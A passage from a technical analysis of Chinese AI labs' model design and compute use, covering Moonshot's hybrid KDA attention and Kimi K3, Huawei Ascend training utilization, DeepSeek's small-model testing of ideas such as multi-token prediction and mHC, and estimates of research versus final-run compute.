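Moonshot's evidence is better because the company compared models that differed only in their attention. *Kimi Linear* describes a hybrid of KDA and MLA as the first to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Each model had 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 47.2 for full attention. On RULER with 128,000 tokens, it scored 84.3, compared with 81.3. The hybrid also needs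 up to 75% less cache and generates text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

Moonshot also varied the proportion of linear layers. Lower perplexity is better.

| KDA layers for each full-attention layer | Perplexity on unseen text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

MiniMax had used seven linear layers for each full-attention layer, and that ratio still beat full attention in Moonshot's tests. So the ratio alone probably doesn't explain MiniMax's trouble. KDA, with its delta rule and adjustable fading, is a more capable design than lightning attention. But perplexity might also not show the weakness in reasoning that MiniMax found, and Moonshot's test models were much smaller than MiniMax-01.

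Both labs have stayed with hybrids. In August 2026, Alibaba published a design report for an architecture called Qwen3.8-Next. *FlashQLA* (2026) cites that report and Alibaba's programs for running Gated DeltaNet faster. Others have copied Moonshot's approach. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), for example, describes a model with 36 KDA layers and 12 full-attention layers.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot put KDA into its largest model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active, and that each token uses 16 of 896 routed experts. The Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers.

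Each KDA layer has 96 heads, so its state contains about 1.6 million numbers. The cache of an MLA layer like K2's reaches that size after about 2,700 tokens, so KDA saves memory on longer texts. If K3's full-attention layers store as much per token as K2's, the cache for a million tokens is about 28 GB, compared with 70 GB for K2. V4-Pro, which compresses the text instead, needs about 8 GB.

Moonshot says K3's "scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times K2's. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes this as how much the model improves for a given amount of compute. The figure combines the effects of the new attention, more experts, better data and training methods, and Attention Residuals, which let a layer choose which earlier layers' outputs to use. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* cites Moonshot's estimate that Attention Residuals alone make training about 25% more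 efficient and add less than 2% to its cost. In the Kimi Linear experiments, KDA produced a gain of about 16%. If these two gains multiply, they give a factor of 1.45, leaving a factor of about 1.7 from other sources. Much of that may well come from better data rather than a more efficient architecture.

In the launch announcement on its product site (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot names another refinement, Per-Head Muon, which orthogonalizes the updates for each attention head separately. Z.ai had already made nearly the same change to get MLA working with Muon in GLM-5. The announcement doesn't include the training compute or the number of chips.

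K3 is the strongest evidence that hybrids work in very large models, although no version with full attention exists for comparison. However, K3 is not a small-budget model. It uses more than three times as many weights per token as K2, and Moonshot apparently had access to good chips. Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), an analysis by Dolphin Research, reports, citing an unnamed industry study, that about 70% of Moonshot's pre-training for its leading models runs on Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips rented abroad.

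### Training on Chinese chips

Training on Huawei's Ascend chips is the work most directly tied to the export controls, because few labs would choose these chips if they could buy Nvidia's. The usual measure of success is utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful training.

| Model | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (dense, 135 billion weights) | 8,192 Ascend | over 50% |
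| Pangu Ultra MoE (718 billion weights), first report | about 6,000 Ascend | 30% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, later figure | about 10,000 Ascend | about 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | 2,048 H800 | 39% of 16-bit peak |

Huawei's first attempts with Pangu Ultra MoE, in 2025, reached only 18.9% utilization. Its engineers simulated many model shapes to find one that suited the chip, then reduced the time lost to traffic between experts and freed up memory. These changes raised utilization to 30%. Huxiu reports a later figure of 41%.

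The Ascend chips were still slow despite high utilization because their peak speed is low. At 30% utilization, the 6,000 chips processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 126 billion per day. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s processed 273 billion per day with a model that had a similar number of active parameters. Each Ascend chip therefore processed roughly a sixth as many tokens as an H800, partly because DeepSeek trained in FP8.

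Z.ai announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend chips. But the main part of GLM-Image started from an existing 9-billion-weight language model, so the training was less than a full pre-training run. Z.ai did not publish the number of chips or their utilization. Its report on the much larger GLM-5 describes running the finished model on seven families of Chinese chips, which is far easier than pre-training on them.

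Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, trained models on a mix of cheaper chips. In March 2025 it described Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion weights. It estimated that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on high-end chips and 5.08 million on lower-end ones, a saving of 20%. Ant identified the chips only by letters and specifications, and some of the specifications match Nvidia products, so Ling-Plus is not clear evidence of training on Chinese hardware. The engineers also had to deal with jumps in the loss, and small differences in how the chips calculate could make the same model train differently when it moved between platforms.

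### DeepSeek's plan for the Ascend 950DT

DeepSeek reportedly plans to start pre-training on Huawei's new Ascend 950DT as early as the end of 2026. The sourcing is weak, since The Information relied on unnamed people and Huxiu repeats its report. It also conflicts with an earlier Bloomberg report, from September, that DeepSeek wanted at least 160,000 of the chips, at about $2.56 billion, for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would use them mainly for inference and continue training on Nvidia chips.

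There is reason for caution, because the Financial Times reported in August 2025, also citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips had failed and that the company had gone back to Nvidia's.

On paper, the 950DT has about half the FP8 arithmetic speed of an H800 and nearly twice the memory, and its links are five times as fast. All 160,000 chips together would have about 40 times the FP8 speed of V3's cluster, but making so many work together is difficult. DeepSeek's communication software for Ascend returns expert results at 347 GB/s per chip when the experts are spread over 8 chips, but at only 278 GB/s when they are spread over 128. Huawei advertises one failure every 300 hours per thousand chips, which would mean one every 19 hours in a cluster of 16,000. Huawei has tested training a model the size of V4-Flash on the new system but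 has not published utilization figures. The full order would take at least 18 months to deliver, so DeepSeek could hardly use all of these chips before 2028.

### What American labs invented or also use

An American researcher who later joined OpenAI developed Muon with his collaborators. Moonshot contributed QK-Clip and the changes that made Muon work in large models. Nvidia now supports Muon in its training software and names Kimi K2 and GLM-5 as models trained with it.

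Researchers in Switzerland and the United States published the basic version of linear attention in 2020, and researchers at MIT and Nvidia developed Gated DeltaNet, on which both Qwen3-Next and KDA build. Nvidia's Nemotron models are also hybrids, with Mamba layers. Nvidia has no trouble getting chips, so a shortage can't be the only reason to build such models.

DeepSeek also takes ideas from other labs. V4 makes a small addition to the attention formula that lets an attention head give every token almost no weight, and DeepSeek credits OpenAI as one of the sources for this change.

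Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish few details about their best models, so it is harder to tell what they use in them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) concludes that American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's innovations without disclosing them, and that others were new, but it doesn't specify which. American labs have no reason to train on Ascend chips, though Google has long trained its models on chips it designed itself.

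## How DeepSeek tests ideas on small models

V3's pre-training occupied all 2,048 H800s for about 54 days, so DeepSeek did not have enough compute to train a full-size model with and without each new method. Instead, according to Zhao and colleagues, its researchers test each change extensively on small models, do a little tuning on a large one, and then put all the changes that passed into a single full training run.

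Testing ideas on small models only works if the results are a good guide to large models. DeepSeek studied this question in its January 2024 paper on DeepSeek LLM, its first general language models.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

As training compute grows, a model's loss falls roughly along a simple curve:

L = A · C^(−b)

C is the training compute in FLOP, and A and b are constants that a lab fits to its own results. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line, so a lab can train a series of small models, draw a line through their losses and extend it to the size it plans to build.

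According to *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), DeepSeek used eight compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and tried ten combinations of model size and data at each. Loss falls as a power of compute, and the exponent b is usually small. If b is 0.05, close to what Moonshot later found for its own models, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

Training DeepSeek's 67B model took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 2,700 times as much as the largest of these small runs. With the same value of b, its loss should be about a third lower than theirs. DeepSeek reported that the losses of the 67B model and a 7B model were both close to the predicted values.

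OpenAI had already predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI's formula also has a constant term for the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove.

A prediction of this kind assumes that the large model trains with suitable settings, which nobody can search for at full size. DeepSeek therefore fitted formulas for the settings too:

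batch size in tokens = 0.2920 · C^0.3271

learning rate = 0.3118 · C^(−0.1250)

compute per token = 0.1715 · C^0.5243

training tokens = 5.8316 · C^0.4757

With ten times the compute, a lab should train a larger model, one that uses 3.3 times as much compute per token, on 3.0 times as many tokens. For the 67B model, the first two formulas give a batch size of about 19 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.00032, which are the settings DeepSeek used.

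DeepSeek's scaling formulas fit V3 less well. For V3's training compute, the batch-size formula gives about 32 million tokens, but DeepSeek used 63 million. DeepSeek derived the formulas from dense models, so a mixture-of-experts model like V3 probably needs its own.

The formulas also depend only on total compute, whereas *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports that the best learning rate depends separately on model size and the amount of data, and the best batch size mainly on the amount of data. Because DeepSeek increased model size and data together, its falling learning rate may mostly reflect larger models rather than longer training, as *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) points out.

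A lab also cannot safely borrow another lab's formula. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes fitting one on models of about 5 and 10 billion weights. The result depended strongly on the formula's mathematical form and on which text the developers used to measure the loss. For the same batch size, the fitted formula gave a learning rate about 60% higher than another developer's formula did, after a rough correction for different training schedules.

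### How an idea reaches the full run

Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use the training cluster's chips at any time without approval. Once an idea showed promise, the company would assign more people and chips to it. Liang said that MLA began with one young researcher's personal interest, and that a team then spent months getting it to work. He was describing his own company, but the published experiments look much like his account, with several small tests followed by one or two large ones.

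The table lists the main tests that DeepSeek has published. Sizes are total weights.

| Idea | Test models | Training tokens, in the same order | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 2B, 16B, 145B | 100B, 2T, 245B | V2 (236B) |
| MLA | 16B, 247B | 1.33T, 420B | V2 (236B) |
| Biases for balancing experts | 1B, 3B, 16B, 229B | 100B, 200B, 1.33T, 578B | V3 (671B) |
| FP8 training | 16B, 230B | 1.33T, 0.9T | V3 (671B) |
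| Multi-token prediction | 16B, 229B | 1.33T, 540B | V3 (671B) |
| Native Sparse Attention | 27B | 270B | None, but V4 reuses parts of it |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | 3B, 9B, 27B | 39B, 105B, 262B | V4 (284B and 1.6T) |

DeepSeek tested four of these seven ideas on models with more than 200 billion weights. The largest model in the MLA test was slightly bigger than V2, the model that MLA was meant for. The tests were small mainly in the amount of training text. The large ones for V3 used about 4 to 6% of V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. Testing at this size is not standard practice. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and notes that only some of the original papers include large-scale validation.

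Many of the test models have about 16 or 230 billion weights because these sizes are close to those of V2-Lite and V2. DeepSeek tested V3's new methods on the previous generation, for which it already had working code and good settings. It probably also reused a 16B model with MLA from an earlier test as the model without multi-token prediction, which would have saved one of the two small training runs. The two models have exactly the same BBH and MMLU scores.

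Testing ideas one at a time can miss ways they interfere with each other. Z.ai encountered such interference when MLA did badly with the Muon algorithm. DeepSeek doesn't test all its changes together at full size until the last step, the full run.

### Multi-token prediction

A language model normally learns to predict only the next token. In 2024, Meta researchers led by Fabian Gloeckle proposed training it to predict several future tokens at once, with a separate output layer for each. This gives the model more to learn from at every position and may help it plan ahead.

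DeepSeek changed the design. In Meta's version, the extra output layers all work from the same vector, so the one that predicts the second token doesn't know what the first one is. DeepSeek's version works in sequence. Take the text "the cat sat on the mat". At "cat", the main model predicts "sat". An extra module then combines the main model's vector for "cat" with the vector for the actual next token, "sat", and predicts "on":

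h′(i) = M · [h(i); e(i + 1)]

Here h(i) is the main model's output vector at position *i*, e(i + 1) is the vector of the following token, and the matrix M shrinks the combined vector back to normal size. One transformer layer processes h′(i), and the main model's own output layer turns the result into a prediction. V3 has one such module and so predicts two tokens ahead. Its training objective is

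total loss = loss on the next token + λ · loss on the token after it

with λ = 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares models trained with and without the multi-token prediction module. DeepSeek removed the module before testing, so both versions took the same amount of compute to run.

| | 15.7B, without | 15.7B, with | 228.7B, without | 228.7B, with |
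|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile (bits per byte) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| BBH | 39.0 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| MMLU | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| HumanEval | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |

The module improved eight of ten measures in the small model and nine of ten in the large one. The biggest gain was nine points on HumanEval, but that is only about 15 problems, because the test has 164. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the extra arithmetic the module adds to training, about 4% based on V3's dimensions. Still, so many small improvements in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

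The models got better at mathematics and programming, but their loss, which measures how well they predict ordinary text, hardly changed. If DeepSeek had judged the idea by loss alone, as labs often do with small models, it would have seen no reason to keep it.

After training, the module's guess can also serve as a draft that the main model checks. Zhao and colleagues say that 80 to 90% of these guesses are right, and that using them makes generation 1.8 times as fast for each user but slightly reduces the system's total throughput. DeepSeek kept the module unchanged in V4 because it considered V3 sufficient proof that the module works.

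### Wider connections between layers

In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector it received:

x ← x + F(x)

F stands for the attention or feed-forward computation. The original vector passes through the sum unchanged, which keeps signals at a reasonable size even in very deep models. Engineers call this path the residual stream.

Hyper-connections, which ByteDance researchers proposed in 2024, replace the single stream with several, usually four. Each layer reads a mixture of them, and the streams also mix with each other:

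X ← B · X + P · F(A · X)

X now holds four vectors. A mixes them into one input for the layer, P distributes the layer's output among the four, and the 4 × 4 matrix B mixes the four with one another. The layer still works on a vector of normal size, so the amount of arithmetic barely increases. *mHC*, a DeepSeek paper (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), reports that learned mixing lowered the loss by 0.027 in a preliminary test, and that B alone accounted for 0.022.

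B also causes the trouble, because a signal crossing the model is multiplied by each layer's B in turn, and nothing keeps the product of these matrices near a sensible size. DeepSeek's 27-billion-weight test model has 30 layers with two such steps each. If each of the 60 steps amplifies the signal by just 14%, the total amplification is about 3,000-fold, close to the peak Xie and colleagues measured. The model's loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 training steps, or 63 billion tokens, so a shorter test would have missed the problem.

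DeepSeek's solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every B to be doubly stochastic. Its entries can't be negative, and each row and each column must add up to 1. With two streams, for example, B could be

| | From stream 1 | From stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To stream 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| To stream 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the streams contain the numbers 10 and 2, they become 7.6 and 4.4. The values move closer together, but their sum is still 12. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the guarantee holds through any number of layers.

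To get such a matrix, the software makes every entry positive with an exponential function. It then divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats this 20 times. The result is only approximately doubly stochastic, but the largest amplification across the whole 27B model fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6.

Using four streams greatly increases memory traffic. Without optimization, the connections read 21 vectors per layer instead of 2 and write 13 instead of 1. DeepSeek merged several operations so the chip reads data fewer times, recomputed some results instead of storing them, and adapted DualPipe to hide the additional communication. With these changes, mHC makes training 6.7% slower.

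All the test models are small versions of V3's design. In the test model with 27 billion weights, mHC lowered the final loss by 0.021 compared with ordinary connections.

| 27B model | Ordinary | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
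| TriviaQA | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

The unstable version did better than ordinary connections on every benchmark in the paper. A lab that looked only at final scores would have approved it, and a much larger training run might then have failed. DeepSeek found the problem because it also tracked the loss, the gradients and the size of the signals during training.

mHC's advantage shrank only slightly as the test models grew from 3 to 27 billion weights. DeepSeek also trained a 3-billion-weight model on 1.05 trillion tokens to see how the advantage changes over longer training. But V4-Pro has about 60 times as many weights as the largest published test model and was trained on about 125 times as many tokens. Xie and colleagues say that larger internal experiments confirmed the results, but they give no figures.

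Yang and Gao (2026), who work outside DeepSeek, report in *mHC-lite* that the repair leaves some instability because 20 rounds of rescaling only approximate the constraint. They instead build the matrix as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which just reorder the streams, so it is doubly stochastic by construction. Their version performed at least as well as the original and trained faster with simple code. V4 uses the original method with 20 rounds.

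### When small tests mislead

Some improvements shrink as models grow. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) compared algorithms for adjusting a model's weights, using models with 45 million to 2.6 billion of them. Muon and another method beat AdamW at every size, but by less in the larger models. The researchers' own algorithm kept its advantage of up to 40% in compute. Methods that look equally good in a small model can therefore differ considerably in a larger one. Detecting this requires tests at several sizes, which is a good reason for DeepSeek to test mHC at three.

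Other effects reversed in the larger models. Multi-token prediction raised the MMLU score by 3.3 points in the 16B model but lowered it by 0.9 points in the 229B model. The biases for balancing experts showed the same reversal. DeepSeek reports one run per setting, so the reversals could be random variation between runs. The large models also trained on less than half as much text as the small ones, so size may not be the cause. DeepSeek adopted both methods anyway, which seems reasonable given how many other scores improved.

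The most serious cases are effects that don't appear in small models at all. In its expanded account of R1, DeepSeek says it first tried reinforcement learning on a dense 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method worked only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion weights or more. If DeepSeek had strictly required ideas to succeed on small models first, it would have ended the project. Size was probably not the whole explanation, though, since researchers in Singapore later got good AIME results from a 7B Qwen model that already had strong mathematical training.

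Gloeckle's team at Meta saw something similar with multi-token prediction. In programming tests on models from 300 million to 13 billion weights, the technique made the smallest models worse and helped only the larger ones. MiniMax found out only after building large models that its hybrid attention weakened reasoning.

Instability is especially likely to appear late, because it can depend on model size, training length and the combination of methods. V3's training went smoothly, but V4's loss jumped repeatedly. V4 had introduced Muon, mHC, a new attention design and a different way of routing tokens in the first layers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that going back to an earlier saved state stopped the jumps only temporarily.

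DeepSeek stopped the jumps by capping certain values inside the experts at 10 and by using slightly older weights to choose experts. The second method, called anticipatory routing, loads each batch a few steps early, chooses its experts with the weights at that point, and stores the choices until the model trains on the batch. Training takes about 20% longer while this method is active, so DeepSeek uses it only for a while after a jump.

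DeepSeek does not say whether it could reproduce the jumps in a smaller model, or whether one of V4's new components contributed to them. It says it has no full theoretical explanation of why the two remedies work, so it can't be sure they will be enough for a larger model.

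## How much compute the innovations consumed

The best-known figure about DeepSeek, the $5.576 million cost of training V3, excludes the smaller test models that DeepSeek trained first. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data." DeepSeek has never published its total research compute, so it is hard to establish how much those experiments used.

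### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek multiplied the H800 hours used in the final run by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Because the run used DeepSeek's own cluster, the result is an estimated rental cost, not what the company paid. At rents of $1.50 to $3, the total would be $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

R1's cost became public only in September 2025, in the supplement to the Nature version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. A table in the supplement combines R1's cost with V3's.

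| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

R1 seems to cost only $294,000 because it started from a finished V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that this sum comes on top of about $6 million for the base model.

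The table in DeepSeek's V3 report has a line for post-training, although CSIS writes that the $5.6 million excludes it. The table has no entry for training the earlier R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning during post-training. The reported cost of R1 is also incomplete. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using A100s, and did not count those hours.

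### Does the figure add up?

The rule of 6 FLOP per token and active weight gives V3's pre-training compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The GPU-hours give a similar estimate. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, which over 2.664 million GPU-hours (9.6 billion seconds) comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is higher than the rule-of-thumb estimate because the rule omits the computation that compares tokens with one another in attention. Zhao and colleagues include that computation in their count of 250 billion FLOP per token, which over 14.8 trillion tokens also gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

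All these inputs come from DeepSeek, so they show only that its account is consistent. For a partly independent check, we can use the assumptions that researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks compute in AI, apply to other Chinese labs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pre-training uses 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed. With their peak speed for 8-bit training, V3 would have taken 1.7 to 4.0 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek's figure of 2.66 million is well within that range, so this check gives no reason to doubt it.

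### What 36 innovations took to develop

In July 2025, Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published the most systematic estimate of the compute used in such experiments. It covers 36 pre-training innovations used to develop Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or the models those two build on. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including ablations. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips where the paper gave enough detail, and asked some authors for missing figures.

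The original transformer of 2017 took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The entry that used the most compute, Meta's 2024 multi-token prediction paper, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, almost ten thousand times as much. Across the catalogue, excluding papers that used almost no compute, the FLOP per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Compute per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as benefiting from cheaper chips.

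Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of FLOP. Eight of these reorganize a calculation without changing its result, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check whether quality suffers. Many of them still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. The test of one method for splitting a model among chips used a cluster as fast as about 480 H100s.

### What a compute cap would have ruled out

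Barnett then asked which of these innovations researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. About half would have remained possible under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. About half would also have remained possible if hardware had been capped at the speed of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

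The half of the entries that fall within the GPT-2 cap are mostly older ones, though. All eight of the catalogue's 2024 entries, including every DeepSeek entry, used more compute than GPT-2. The catalogue gives no chip speeds for DeepSeek's methods or for eight other entries, so the hardware cap can't be applied to them.

Barnett's count may still overstate what a cap would prevent, since researchers with less compute would run smaller tests. For example, DeepSeek's test of its biases for balancing experts exceeded the GPT-2 limit only slightly, so a somewhat shorter test would have fit. Testing MLA within the limit would have required models far smaller than those DeepSeek used.

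If the trend continues, the median innovation that needs substantial compute will use about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, almost a third of the compute used in V3's run. Not all of DeepSeek's papers follow this trend. The two 27-billion-parameter models in its 2025 test of Native Sparse Attention used about 10²² FLOP together, less than a tenth of what the MLA comparison used a year earlier.

### DeepSeek's published experiments

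Five entries in the catalogue are DeepSeek's. One of them, fill-in-the-middle, is a training method from OpenAI that DeepSeek tested again in 2024. It rearranges some documents so that the model learns to write a missing passage from the text on both sides, which is useful for completing code.

The five entries add up to about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of the compute used to pre-train V3. At the speed of V3's run, this would take about 440,000 H800-hours, or nine days on the whole cluster, and cost about $0.9 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

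These entries leave out other large tests that DeepSeek has published. Barnett's figure for MLA almost exactly matches the compute for the four mixture-of-experts models in DeepSeek's MLA comparison, so it apparently omits three dense 7-billion-weight models that DeepSeek trained to compare older attention designs. For the balancing biases, Barnett counted only the small models in the original paper and not the larger ones in the V3 report. DeepSeek's comparison of FP8 with 16-bit training is also missing, because the catalogue credits 8-bit training to other companies. The table adds estimates for all three, using the 6-FLOP rule and about 2.4 billion active weights for the 16B models and 21 billion for the 230B ones.

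| Test | FLOP | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 1.19 × 10²³ | 3.6% |
| MLA against standard attention | 1.56 × 10²³ | 4.7% |
| Multi-token prediction | 1.74 × 10²³ | 5.3% |
| Fill-in-the-middle | 0.86 × 10²³ | 2.6% |
| Balancing biases, small models | 0.03 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Barnett's five entries together | 5.4 × 10²³ | 16% |
| Older attention designs, three 7B models | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5% |
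| Balancing biases, larger models | 1.8 × 10²³ | 6% |
| FP8 against 16-bit training | 2.6 × 10²³ | 8% |
| All of these tests | 11.5 × 10²³ | 35% |

The published tests therefore took about a third as much compute as V3's pre-training. The true figure may be a little lower, because DeepSeek seems to have used some models as the baseline in more than one test.

V3 also benefited from compute that other organizations had used. Barnett lists 17 innovations in V3, and the 12 that DeepSeek neither developed nor retested took about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than the other five. Meta's work on multi-token prediction accounted for two-thirds of that. This split probably overstates DeepSeek's share because, as Barnett notes, companies tend to cite their own work.

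### Spent and needed

These totals are a lower bound on the compute DeepSeek used, because papers rarely describe failed experiments and leave out early trials, debugging and runs with bad settings. The catalogue also excludes post-training, so it has no entry for GRPO.

Researchers seldom report how much compute they used on experiments left out of a paper, but *DeepLoop* (2026), which studies transformers that pass text through the same layers several times, does. The experiments in the main paper took about 3,700 GPU-hours and the exploratory runs left out of it took another 7,000, so the whole project used almost three times as much compute as the reported experiments. If the same ratio held for DeepSeek's tests, their total compute would be about the same as that of V3's pre-training. But *DeepLoop*'s models were tiny by comparison, and a lab that trains 230-billion-weight test models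 can't repeat runs as freely.

The innovations could have been developed with less compute than these totals. Someone who knew in advance that MLA works could have skipped the tests, and a lab with fewer chips could have settled for weaker evidence. Three-quarters of the compute in the MLA comparison went into the two large models. The two small models used only about 4 × 10²² FLOP and had already shown a difference in the same direction. Stopping there would have saved compute but been riskier, because results often change with model size.

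### Final runs as a share of research spending

Company accounts include the cost of failed and unreported experiments, which papers leave out. MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the companies' released models, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

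| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

The rest went into experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and models that the companies never released.

To estimate the cost of a final run, Denain and Wu take its FLOP from Epoch's database and calculate

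cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The calculation assumes a price of $1.50 to $3 and a utilization of 15 to 35% for pre-training, with lower utilization for reinforcement learning. It runs 50,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. Since companies release models some months after paying for the compute, it matches each period of spending with models released one quarter later.

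The estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million (90% interval). Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (interval 6.4 to 23.5%). This share is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

MiniMax's total may also be too low. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI lists $142 million of research compute for the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu count for four quarters. If the breakdown is right, MiniMax's share is below 22.6%. Z.ai's share is probably too high as well, because its figure includes only compute bought from other companies, not the cost of its own machines.

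The evidence for OpenAI is weaker because it comes from press reports about documents the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. The estimate for final runs depends mostly on GPT-4.5, which Epoch assumes used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That run cost about $130 million under Epoch's lowest assumptions and about $1.2 billion under its highest.

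All three shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Still, none of these corrections is likely to raise a final run's share above half of a lab's research compute.

Denain and Wu expected labs behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders' papers or training on the leaders' models. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to tell whether it holds generally.

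If DeepSeek's shares were similar, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 would imply research compute worth $26 million to $61 million. This rough estimate excludes the research behind DeepSeek's other models of that period. By this estimate, the published tests would account for about 3 to 9% of the compute DeepSeek used outside its final runs. OpenAI spent around a hundred times as much as DeepSeek on research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending for 2025 at about $9 billion.

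### How many chips DeepSeek has

DeepSeek's chip holdings set an upper limit on its research compute, but only part of them is well documented.

| Chips | Number | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 10,000 | DeepSeek's own paper | Strong |
| H800 | At least 2,048 | DeepSeek's own papers | Strong |
| H800 | At least 10,000 | SemiAnalysis, from unnamed sources | Weak |
| H20 | At least 30,000 | SemiAnalysis, from unnamed sources | Weak |
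| H100 | At least 10,000 | SemiAnalysis, from unnamed sources | Disputed |

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the A100 cluster, which dates from 2021 and has about 1,250 servers with eight A100s each. DeepSeek's engineers chose the plug-in version of the chip, which gave them 83% of the speed of Nvidia's own A100 servers at 60% of the price. They added direct links between pairs of chips when language models became important.

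An and colleagues published the number of A100s DeepSeek owned a year before Reuters incorrectly reported, in a September 2025 story carried by CTV News, that DeepSeek had first acknowledged owning A100s in the R1 supplement.

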